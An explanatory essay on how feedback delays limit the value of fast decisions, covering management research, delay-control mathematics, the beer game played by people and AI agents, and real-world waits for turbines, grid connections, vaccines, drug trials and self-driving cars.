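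Kathleen Eisenhardt (1989) studied how top managers made major decisions at eight companies in the fast-changing microcomputer industry, and found that companies that decided quickly tended to perform better. The fast teams used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow teams. They also consulted experienced colleagues at several levels and settled their disagreements as they went. Their speed apparently came from a better way of working, so their performance doesn't show what speed alone would have done.

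Judge and Miller (1991) extended this work to slower industries. Teams that considered many alternatives at the same time decided faster in every setting, but fast decisions were associated with better performance only in fast-changing environments. The drift model predicts roughly this pattern for companies that can act soon after they decide.

The other early results are harder to reconcile, as Shepherd and colleagues describe in their review. In a field experiment where executives made hypothetical choices, Baum and Wally (2003) found that faster decisions were associated with higher growth and profit. Forbes (2005) found that new companies whose managers made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive. Perlow and co-authors (2002) followed one company that made decisions faster and faster until it went bankrupt. They called this a speed trap, and it suggests that hurrying can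 lead to more hurrying. Acting again before the last results are in can also cause overreaction. A single bankruptcy can show that a speed trap is possible, but not how common speed traps are.

*Strategic schemas, strategic flexibility, and firm performance* (Nadkarni and Narayanan, 2007) examined how managers at 225 companies in 14 industries thought about their business and how readily the companies changed strategy. It did not examine how long decisions took. In fast industries, companies did better when their managers considered a wide range of factors, which helped the companies stay flexible. In slow ones, they did better when managers concentrated on a few central ideas and stuck to their strategy. A company in a slow industry may therefore gain more from sticking with a good decision than from making the next one sooner.

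Shepherd and colleagues suggested that the earlier studies conflicted because they had left out resources. A company with plenty of money in a growing market can recover from a bad decision, but one mistake may ruin a company in a harsh market. The researchers studied 117 British companies with 50 to 489 employees, asking two senior managers at each about the same recent decision, such as a merger or support for a new product. One manager rated how quickly the team had decided and described the business environment, and the other rated how well the decision had turned out.

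Taking all the companies together, speed had no clear connection with the quality of the decision. A connection appeared when the researchers separated the environments:

| Environment | Scarce resources | Abundant resources |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing | Faster decisions were worse (*t* = −2.23) | Faster decisions were better (*t* = 4.02) |
| Slow-changing | No clear difference (*t* = 0.87) | Possibly slightly worse (*t* = −1.78) |

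The *t* value compares the size of an effect with its uncertainty. In a study of this size, a value above about 2 or below about -2 would be unlikely to arise by chance. A fast-changing market made speed most valuable to companies with plenty of resources and most harmful to companies without them.

The researchers attribute this to a company's ability to correct its mistakes and defend an early lead. Where resources are plentiful, a company that enters a new market too hastily can try again, and its rivals have other opportunities to pursue. Where resources are scarce, the company can't afford another attempt, and its rivals learn from its mistakes and copy what worked. A faster decision cycle gets a company to its next attempt sooner, which is useful only if it can pay for one.

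Shepherd and colleagues conclude that resources are the central influence on whether speed helps, but their figures support this less strongly than they suggest. The effect of speed depended somewhat more on resources than on the rate of change, with coefficients of 0.24 and 0.18, but that difference is small for a sample of 117 companies. The most striking result, that speed did harm in fast-changing markets with scarce resources, also rests on few companies. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, only about three companies would have been well above average for change and well below average for resources, so the estimate for such companies comes mainly from a line fitted to the others.

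The study also covers a single point in time, so it can't establish that speed caused the good decisions. A company with skilled managers may decide both quickly and well. An easy decision may be quick and turn out well because it is easy. The researchers controlled for many other influences, including how thoroughly managers analysed their options and the company's past performance. They also reduced one common source of error by asking different managers about speed and quality. But both managers answered after seeing the outcome, and someone who knows that a merger went badly may remember the decision as rushed.

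Experiments that randomly assigned how long managers had to decide would give better evidence about cause, but few companies would agree to rush a merger for research.

All of these studies are also hard to apply to AI. They compare slower management teams with faster ones, and even a fast team may take weeks to decide on a merger. An AI that decided in a second would be far outside that range.

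## Why acting faster than results arrive can do harm

Suppose the water in a shower takes ten seconds to respond to the tap and is running two degrees too cold. One turn of the right size would fix it. A bather who feels no change repeats the turn every two seconds and makes five turns before the first takes effect. The water ends up eight degrees too hot. If the bather then corrects the new error in the same way, the water ends up too cold by an even larger amount.

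A machine that checked the water a hundred times a second and made the full correction each time would make a thousand turns in those ten seconds.

### The limit on correcting an error

The furniture company can make the same mistake with its stock. Say that deliveries take ten days. Each day the manager orders enough tables to replace the day's sales, plus a fraction *k* of any shortage in the warehouse, and takes no account of tables already on order. The extra tables that arrive today then depend on the shortage ten days ago. If *x* is the shortage and *θ* is the feedback delay, the lag between an action and its first visible effect, then

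d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *θ*)

The left side is the rate at which the shortage changes, and *x*(*t* − *θ*) is the shortage a time *θ* earlier. When *x* is negative, the company has too many tables and the manager orders fewer than it sold. The equation also fits living things that respond late, and *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) uses a version of it.

The outcome depends on *k* multiplied by *θ*. A shortage that swings forever without growing or fading can be written as *x* = cos(*ωt*), where *ω* sets the speed of the swing. Its rate of change is −*ω* sin(*ωt*), while the ordering rule makes the rate of change −*k* cos(*ωt* − *ωθ*). As *k* increases, the two first agree when *ωθ* = π/2, which turns the cosine into a sine, and *k* = *ω*. The shortage therefore swings steadily when *kθ* = π/2, or about 1.57, and each full swing takes four delays. If *kθ* is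 smaller, the shortage dies away, and if it is larger, the swings grow.

For a shortage that fades without swinging, *x* = e^(−*rt*), the equation gives *k* = *r*e^(−*rθ*). The right side is largest when *r* = 1/*θ*, where it equals 1/(e*θ*), so a smooth recovery is possible only if *kθ* is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. At that limit, the remaining shortage eventually shrinks by roughly 63% in each period of length *θ*. A smaller *k* slows the recovery, and a larger *k* causes swings that also take longer to fade.

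*On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014) derives both limits by elementary mathematics, and the general solution in *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives the rates for any other value of *k*. With a ten-day delay, they work out as follows:

| Share of the visible shortage ordered each day (*k*) | What happens to the shortage |
|---|---|
| 2% | Fades smoothly, with a time constant of 39 days |
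| 3.7% | Fades smoothly, with a time constant of 10 days |
| 10% | Swings every 47 days, each swing about a fifth the size of the last |
| 15.7% | Swings every 40 days and never settles |
| 20% | Swings every 38 days, each swing nearly twice the size of the last |

A faster computer helps only a little. If the manager takes a day to decide, the total delay and the best time constant for this rule are both 11 days. An instant decision reduces both to ten days. That is a speed-up of 1.1, which matches Amdahl's ceiling of 1 + *d*/*w* for a one-day decision (*d*) and a ten-day wait (*w*).

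Frequent checking causes trouble if each check leads to a full-sized correction, because that raises *k*, the amount corrected per day. A machine that checked the warehouse every second could do as well as the manager by ordering a tiny fraction of the shortage each time.

### Counting what is already on the way

A sensible manager would subtract the tables already on order from any new order. John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, illustrates the failure to do this with a diner who is still hungry because the first meal hasn't arrived, and so orders another every time the waiter passes (Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*). Dinners soon cover the diner's table.

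Control engineers design controllers to account for past actions that have not yet taken effect. In 1957, the engineer Otto Smith described a controller, now known as the Smith predictor, that runs a model of the process alongside the real one. The model predicts what those actions will do, and the controller corrects only the error that will remain.

For the furniture company, let *y* be the shortage minus the extra tables on order. A new order reduces *y* at once. A delivery leaves *y* unchanged, because it reduces the shortage and the tables on order by the same amount. If the manager orders a fraction *k* of *y* each day, then

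d*y*/d*t* = −*k* · *y*

The delay has disappeared from the equation, so *k* can be as large as the manager likes without causing swings.

If a burst pipe ruins 100 tables, the simple rule takes about 54 days to bring the shortage below five at the fastest setting that avoids a surplus. Raising *k* to 5% a day cuts this to about 34 days but causes a small surplus later. A manager who keeps track of outstanding orders can order all 100 replacements immediately and have them in ten days.

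During those ten days, though, the company is 100 tables short whatever the manager does. If another pipe bursts on day 5, replacements for the tables it ruins arrive on day 15. The predictor can account for the company's past orders, but it can't predict a burst pipe, and correcting for any surprise takes the full ten days.

A controller that relies on a model of delivery times can order too much if the model is wrong, and the faster it corrects shortages, the more it can over-order. Suppose the model assumes that deliveries take ten days when they really take twelve, and the controller doesn't check what has arrived. On day ten it counts the 100 tables it ordered as delivered, but the warehouse is still short, so it orders another 100. A controller that corrected only 10% of the shortage each day would order about two unnecessary tables before the first delivery arrived.

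A company usually knows what it has ordered, but not what its rivals have. Sterman points out that booms and slumps are especially likely in farming, commercial construction and machine tools, where investments take a long time to complete and nobody knows everyone else's plans. If ten builders see the same shortage of offices and each starts enough to fill it, there will be a glut even if every firm keeps good records of its own projects.

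### People in the beer game

Sterman's experiment, published in 1989, tested whether people keep track of their orders. In the beer distribution game, four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they choose how much beer to order from the next business up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive even when the supplier has it in stock. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case a business owes its customer costs a dollar. The players are not allowed to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what drinkers buy.

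In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, drinkers bought four cases a week until week five, and eight a week from then on. That single change set off large swings in every game. The factory's orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases, so a rise of four cases in what drinkers bought became a rise of 28 in what the factory ordered. Managers call this growth in swings the *bullwhip effect*. On average, teams spent ten times as much as they would have with the best version of a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

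Sterman then worked out from each player's orders how much of the beer already on order the player had taken into account. The average was 34%, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds. One factory manager ignored the beer on order and each week ordered about two-thirds of the gap between actual and desired stock, and the shortage turned into a glut of 69 cases. Another counted all the beer on order and corrected about a third of the gap each week, and this manager's orders varied less than the distributor's.

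The best ordering rule in Sterman's simulations counted all the beer on order and corrected the whole gap every week. Players who kept track of their orders could therefore correct the gap quickly without harm, as the mathematics of the predictor implies.

Most players blamed the customers for the swings. When asked afterwards to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a large rise followed by a collapse. Uncertainty about demand can't explain all of the swings, because *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) still found them when every player knew the range of likely demand.

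The game delays results and also makes coordination difficult, so some of the loss comes from having four separate players. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, removed the coordination problem by giving one person a stock to manage. Performance still got much worse as the delays lengthened and the side effects of each decision grew stronger.

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer used a simulated forest fire in which the player is a fire chief who sends out crews. The fire spreads while the crews are travelling, and players did much worse when the crews' reports reached them late. Late orders, slow crews and late reports all look the same to the chief, because in each case nothing seems to be happening. Without more information, the chief can't tell whether to send another crew or wait for news of the first.

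Practice helps, though researchers disagree about how much. Fu and Gonzalez found that people's results in the beer game improved significantly when they played it repeatedly. *Testing Dynamic Decision Making Under Real-Time Pressure* used a scuba-diving simulator that ran without pausing, and found that delays hurt performance, but less so with practice. Players in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* also improved on average, but complex feedback harmed them as much as before.

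### Do AI agents overreact too?

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models from OpenAI and DeepSeek played all four roles in the beer game, a supply-chain simulation. Orders swung more widely at each step up the chain, and the models, like people, gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Replacing one model higher up the chain with a better reasoner made the swings worse and raised the total cost, unless the players could see one another's stock.

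On average, the models' orders varied far less than those of human players in two earlier studies, mostly because a few of the human players' orders varied wildly. The median variances were closer, at 12 to 23 for the models and 20 and 31 in the two human studies.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with more than 100 students. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini ran up costs 33% lower than the student teams did, and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, ran up costs 77% lower. But the models' results varied greatly across 30 runs of an identical game, and GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average. With Qwen in all four roles, orders swung even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents must have caused the swings.

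Long and colleagues tried using more computing for each decision. They had Qwen answer each question 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders remained unstable. They think the model lacked a sound ordering policy, so each new answer could repeat the same faulty reasoning. Training it on simulated supply chains worked much better, cutting the average cost by 40% and halving the variation between games.

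In other tests with delayed results, models often do too little. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 models as buyers for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler over 90 days. In most of the games, customers who received short deliveries gradually ordered less. A fixed buying rule earned an average of $6,412. Only three models beat it, led by GPT-6 Astra with $7,749.

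The nine models that Bansal and colleagues studied closely all bought less than the fixed rule did. In 79% of the cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been sold out for seven days, then ran out on nine of the next ten days. In 21% of the relevant games, the models wrote that falling orders were connected with their own short deliveries, and in only 4% they also protected all their customers within the next three days.

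*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had models manage imports for 26 weeks, choosing between sea freight, which took three weeks and cost $4 a unit, and air freight, which arrived the next week and cost $15. Four models identified 84% to 88% of hidden problems, such as a failing supplier, usually within a week. Even so, two of them did worse overall than a rule that ignored every warning sign. After spotting a problem, these two ran out of stock less often than the better models, but their precautions seem to have cost more than they saved.

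The difference may come from what the models could see. In the beer game, they see unfilled orders pile up, which encourages them to order more. At the wholesaler, shoppers who find an empty shelf leave no record, so a shortage can look like weak demand. None of these tests measures the effect of thinking speed, because the simulated week or day doesn't advance until the agent has finished.

Models do much better when they write an ordering rule instead of placing each order themselves. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) described a stock problem with delivery delays to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it for a general method. The model wrote a program that projects future stock and uses the projection to place orders, much like a Smith predictor. Across 19 versions of the problem, the program's costs averaged 1.3% below those of the best published method that Baek used for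 comparison. Baek specified every cost and delay exactly, which real companies can rarely do.

### When it pays to wait

A buyer who orders too much can often correct the mistake by ordering less next time. Some actions are much harder to undo, so it can be better to wait for information before taking them, even when acting now looks profitable.

Suppose the furniture company can build a production line for £1 million. The line will earn £1.6 million over its life if a new style of table catches on, and £600,000 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and in a year the company will know which to expect. Building now gives an average profit of £100,000, ignoring interest.

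If the company waits a year, it loses that year's earnings, say £100,000, but it builds only if the style has caught on. It has an even chance of making £500,000 or nothing, so waiting is worth £250,000 on average, which is £150,000 more than building at once. Economists call the right to postpone such a decision a *real option*.

The advantage disappears if any of three things changes:

- **The company can undo the decision.** If it could sell the line for £850,000 after a bad first year, it would lose only £50,000 in that case. Building now would then make an average of £275,000, and waiting would no longer pay.
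- **Waiting brings no news.** If the company would know no more in a year than it does now, it would lose the first year's earnings for nothing.
- **A rival may get there first.** If there were more than a 60% chance that a competitor would take the whole market during the year, building now would be better. On a stock exchange that chance is close to 100%, which is why traders don't wait.

Deb and Krishnan's import game shows how hard it can be to judge when to wait. In the first week after traffic through the Suez Canal collapses, a false alarm looks the same as a real closure. The manager can pay $30 for a briefing that reveals which it is before choosing a slower and more expensive route around Africa. But when a port is congested, waiting for it to clear before ordering is an expensive mistake, because goods ordered during the congestion arrive about when it ends.

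A fast decider also loses less by waiting than a slow one. If the company's board took three months to approve the production line after the good news came, the company would lose about another £25,000 in earnings, but it would lose almost nothing if an AI could approve the line within a second.

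## How long physical, biological and legal processes take

The furniture company's waits are imaginary, and real ones are often longer. A buyer who orders a large gas turbine in 2026 can expect delivery in about 2031. If the buyer took a week to decide, deciding instantly would shorten the five years by about 0.4%. But much of the wait comes from a full order book, which can shrink in ways that a cell's growth time can't. Knowing the cause of each wait therefore helps in estimating what a fast AI could do.

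### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, expects very capable AI to meet similar shortages, and guesses at five things that will hold it back:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
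- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but accelerators give them too little data to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people do now.
- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, and they change their habits slowly.
- Physical laws limit how fast a signal can travel and how many transistors fit on a chip.

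Some of these processes make the waiting time, *w*, longer, while others limit what anyone can learn by waiting. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only 20 days. Once the forecaster has the right model, thinking faster about the same measurements doesn't extend the forecast.

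Amodei expects many of the limits to loosen. An AI held up by animal experiments might find a way to get the same answers from cells in a dish. It might also help build a bigger accelerator or help governments improve the clinical trial system. He expects the limits to hold AI back badly at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them, though never around the laws of physics.

Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI will fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take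 time and researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times.

The CRISPR story does suggest that ideas can be scarcer than laboratory time, though CRISPR's importance is easier to see in hindsight. A biologist in 1990 could have studied any of thousands of odd features of bacteria, and would have needed experiments to find out which ones were useful.

A commenter on a forum copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei concedes too much. The commenter asks how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck has no workaround, given many times more thought than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. Probably nobody could, but people would still have to build and test the workaround, which takes time.

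### Floors, queues and permissions

Delays have three main causes. A *floor* is the time that a physical or biological process needs even when nothing else delays it. A *queue* forms when people want more of something than its suppliers can provide. A *rule or consent* causes delay when somebody has to approve an action or the law gives others time to object.

| Process | Typical duration | Main cause |
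|---|---|---|
| An *E. coli* bacterium divides in ideal conditions | 20 minutes | Floor |
| A human cell divides in a laboratory dish | About a day | Floor |
| A container ship sails from Shanghai to Los Angeles | About two weeks | Floor |
| An advanced chip passes through a factory | About three months | Floor |
| A company builds a chip factory | About two years | Floor, plus rules |
| A US buyer receives a large power transformer (2025) | Two and a half years | Queue |
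| A buyer receives a large gas turbine (2026) | Five years | Queue |
| A US power plant gets connected and running (early 2026) | 4.8 years | Queue and rules |
| Phase 1 trial: is the drug safe? | Several months | Floor, plus rules |
| Phase 2 trial: does it seem to work? | Several months to two years | Floor, plus rules |
| Phase 3 trial: does it work in a large group? | One to four years | Floor, plus rules |
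| A US federal civil lawsuit reaches trial | About three years | Queue and rules |
| A US agency writes a major regulation | About four years | Rules |
| Congress passes a major statute | Days to years | Consent |

The trial durations are typical ranges from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The figure for regulations is an average that the US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 for 16 rules, which took from one year to nearly 14. It is a rough guide because the sample was small and is now old.

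The minimum time a process takes depends on the method used. The ship needs two weeks because it covers about 10,500 kilometres at about 33 kilometres an hour. It could go faster, but the fuel it burns per kilometre rises roughly with the square of its speed, so sailing 20% faster takes about 44% more fuel. An aeroplane makes the trip in half a day, but table legs are too heavy and cheap to justify the price of air freight.

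Chips take months to make because a factory builds them up in layers, through hundreds of steps that have to happen in order. Building the factory takes longer, and the time varies by country. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that chip factories took an average of about 680 days from the start of construction to production. In the 2010s the average was about 920 days in the United States and 675 in China. Physical processes such as the setting of concrete take the same time in both countries, so most of the eight-month difference must come from permits, labour and the way companies organise the work.

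### The queue for heavy equipment

Power plants and data centres need large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. In 2010 these took 5 to 16 months to arrive, according to a US Department of Energy study cited in Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 128 weeks, or about 29 months, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie published in Power Magazine.

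If building a transformer takes no longer than it did in 2010, the queue accounts for at least 13 of those 29 months and possibly more than 24. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, describes one American factory that quoted a five-year wait.

Manufacturers can't easily shorten the queue by building large transformers in advance, because they make an average of only about 1.3 to each design, according to ARPA-E (2026), the US government's energy research agency. The largest weigh about 400 tons, so spares are also hard to move to where they're needed. An AI might save more time by helping electricity companies settle on a few standard designs than by placing orders instantly, but the companies would still have to agree.

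Gas turbines show how such a queue grows. Worldwide orders reached 110 gigawatts in late 2025, while factories could make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. At that rate, each year's orders take about 20 months to build, so the queue gets about eight months longer every year.

According to company figures reported in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026), the three largest gas turbine manufacturers had about 220 gigawatts of turbines on order by August 2026. At its late-2025 capacity, the whole industry would need more than three years to build them. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), the head of Mitsubishi Power's European business put the delivery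 time at five years.

An executive at Siemens Energy told S&P Global that customers were willing to pay extra for faster delivery of turbines. This gets one buyer a turbine sooner by making another wait longer. A fast and wealthy AI could shorten its own wait this way, but unless the factories expand, a thousand of them bidding against one another would mostly raise the price.

The makers are expanding their factories, but they are short of skilled workers and components. They also have reason to be careful, since they could create a glut, as Sterman's office builders did.

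### Waiting for permission

Before a new US power plant can connect to the grid, engineers study how it would affect the lines and the other plants. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) found that the median time from a developer's request to a running plant was under two years for plants finished in 2000–2007 and over four for those finished in 2018–2024. According to the American Public Power Association, the next edition put the median at more than five years in 2025, with well over three of those years passing before the developer and the grid operator signed an agreement.

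Most of the projects in the queue will never be built. By the end of 2025, developers had completed only 13% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and had withdrawn 75%. Each request still takes up engineers' time. An AI that prepared a thousand applications in an afternoon would make this worse, unless the operator could also study them a thousand times faster. Several operators have started using AI for these studies.

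Some of the delay comes from the rules. Texas lets a plant connect before the grid has all the upgrades it might need, but the grid operator can tell the plant to produce less when the lines are full. According to a bill summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country. The summary is an argument for copying the Texan rules, so it isn't a neutral source, but two years is a large share of a five-year wait. The national median wait also fell from 5.5 years to 4.8 in the first half of 2026, after developers withdrew a record number of requests in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

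The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures are hindering the development* reports that permits delay long-distance power lines more than equipment does, especially in rich countries. An analyst who looked only at the four-year wait for a transformer could miss that the power line itself has no permit.

Courts and legislatures deliberately build in delay. A defendant in a US federal lawsuit normally has 21 days to answer the complaint, even if a lawyer's AI could write the answer in a minute, because the defendant needs time to find a lawyer and decide what to do. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and consider them. AI can help people write comments and help officials read them, but the public still needs time to hear about the proposal.

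*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) says that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses. That is an impression rather than a measurement, and the time Congress takes varies widely. Senators introduced the first version of the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, in June 2020, and the president signed the final law in August 2022. In March 2020, a $2 trillion pandemic relief law took eight days from the introduction of its text in the Senate to the president's signature. The relief law moved faster because enough people wanted the same thing at once, not because any physical process had sped up.

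### What an emergency can remove

The COVID-19 vaccines show which parts of a long process give way under pressure. The record for a new vaccine had been about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Moderna's took 11 months:

- **11 January 2020:** Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence.
- **13 January:** Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of the vaccine.
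- **16 March:** The first volunteer received a dose.
- **27 July:** The phase 3 trial began, with about 30,000 volunteers.
- **18 December:** The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use.

The design took two days out of 342. If an AI had produced it instantly, the whole process would have been 1.006 times faster.

The US government paid for factories and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so production didn't have to wait for the trial. Regulators reduced regulatory delays by letting companies plan one phase while the previous one was still running and by reviewing data as they came in.

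Biological processes took up most of the remaining time. Volunteers received their second dose 28 days after the first, and the trial counted infections only from 14 days after that, so no volunteer could provide useful evidence in the first six weeks. Enough people then had to fall ill for the main analysis, which used 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group. That gives an efficacy of 1 − 11/185, or about 94%. Twice as many volunteers would have produced that many cases in about half the time, but would not have shortened the initial six weeks.

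Even the wait for infections was partly a choice. Researchers could have deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the virus, which would have been faster but put healthy people at risk. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Counting from the first dose in March, that is about two and a half weeks longer than the six-week minimum. On that schedule, the FDA would have had to give up the two months of safety data it wanted for at least half the volunteers after their second dose.

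Even in wartime, building a factory and starting production took much longer than planning the layout. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the company in San Diego that designed the B-24 bomber. In his memoir, he describes sketching the layout of a new bomber factory overnight in a hotel room. Workers broke ground at Willow Run in Michigan that spring. Ford finished its first complete bomber there in September 1942, about 20 months after Sorensen's visit, and in 1944 the factory was producing about one an hour.

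Sorensen's decision took one night, the first bomber took 20 months and reaching the full production rate took about three years. In between, Ford had to make thousands of special tools, train workers and keep changing the tools as the air force changed the design. The government shortened the wait for steel, machines and labour by shutting out other buyers, and American carmakers stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942. Governments trying to raise missile production today also have to wait for tools and parts, but they have far less power to take them from other industries.

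In both emergencies, a government paid in advance and most people cooperated. A buyer without a government's authority would have had to wait in the usual queues.

### A drug designed with AI

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is among the furthest along in development of the drugs that AI helped design. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a drug candidate ready for the last laboratory and animal tests.

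The first volunteer took the drug in November 2021. Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results of an early phase 2 trial in June 2025, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. By then the drug had been in human testing for 43 months, more than twice as long as it took to find the candidate, and it still needed larger trials.

The 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks. Most of the 43 months went to recruiting them, preparing the trials, running the earlier safety tests and analysing the results, so a good part of that time wasn't spent waiting for biological processes. At the end of the trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about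 18 people.

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimated that a typical drug took 13.5 years from the first work on its target to its launch. Finding a candidate drug took 4.5 of those years, and final laboratory and animal tests, clinical trials and approval took the other nine. Finding the candidate in 18 months would reduce the total to 10.5 years, making the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. Finding it instantly would make the process 1.5 times as fast, which is the limit under Amdahl's law for these figures.

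A better drug would shorten the trials too. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, and the statistics bear this out. In a standard trial design, the number of patients needed in each group is about

16 / *δ*²

where *δ* is the drug's effect divided by the usual spread between patients. A drug with a *δ* of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group. If *δ* is 0.4, 100 are enough. Doubling the effect therefore cuts the number of patients by three-quarters, and a clinic that recruits ten a month could finish recruiting years earlier.

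The time each patient spends in a drug trial is harder to shorten. Doctors who want to know whether a drug still works after a year have to wait a year, or find an early sign that reliably predicts the later result. Amodei sees this as a particular problem for drugs against ageing, which takes decades.

He expects each drug to take about a year from start to finish, with very many in progress at once. Medicine as a whole can gain a great deal from developing so many drugs in parallel, but a patient with a rare disease depends on how long one particular drug takes.

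### Speed limits on innovation and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can become useful. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) divides progress into invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (people deciding to use the products) and diffusion (changes to organisations, laws and habits). They expect each stage to have its own speed limit, and AI's full effects to take decades.

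The stages feed back into one another. Narayanan says in his slides, titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. But it can only learn from doing a job after someone lets it do that job.

Better software let developers test self-driving cars in more realistic traffic, which gave them better data for improving the software. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in a similar way by playing chess against itself, and it surpassed every human player after about three hours of training, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of road testing could be only somewhat larger than the last to keep people safe, whereas AlphaZero could lose games without harming anyone.

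Suppose a developer has driven 1,000 test miles and needs 100 million. If each round of testing can be ten times as large as the last, the developer gets there in five rounds. If each can only be twice as large, it takes 17. At a year per round, the more cautious schedule takes 17 years instead of five, however fast the engineers work between rounds.

Waymo is still finding faults in its self-driving cars on public roads. *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the company recalled about 4,000 cars in 2026 because some had driven into freeway construction zones. Some passed signs for closed ramps in Phoenix, and others drove between the cones marking a closed lane in San Francisco. Roadworks are common, but their signs, cones and lanes can be combined in many different ways.

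### Bold adopters and fast learners

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both halves of this argument. On adoption, it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Few hospitals have a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in a study the AI Futures Project cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval. Reported AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

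Such figures count people who have used AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Both measures quickly went out of date, and neither distinguishes trying a tool from reorganising work around it.

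In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, explains why the two keep disagreeing. Narayanan is asking when AI will have changed every job, which depends on the last adopters, while Cotra is asking when AI will first have an explosive effect somewhere, which depends on the first adopters. People who use AI illegally are also unlikely to wait for a regulator's approval.

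The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars were slow to develop because their software learned inefficiently. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours. If future AI needs no more examples than a teenager does, the decades-long learning loop disappears.

More efficient learning would help. In the arithmetic above, software that needed a hundredth of the data would need a million miles instead of 100 million. That cuts five rounds to three if each round can be ten times larger than the last, and 17 to ten if each can only double. A hundredfold improvement in learning therefore saves less than half the time, unless people also accept larger rounds. Software that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need hardly any rounds.

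Even after software learns to drive well, its developer has to show that it does. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident of a lower rate, a developer needs 275 million miles without a death, however much driving the software learned from. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars could do it in about six weeks, but a regulator would have to allow that many unproven cars onto the roads.

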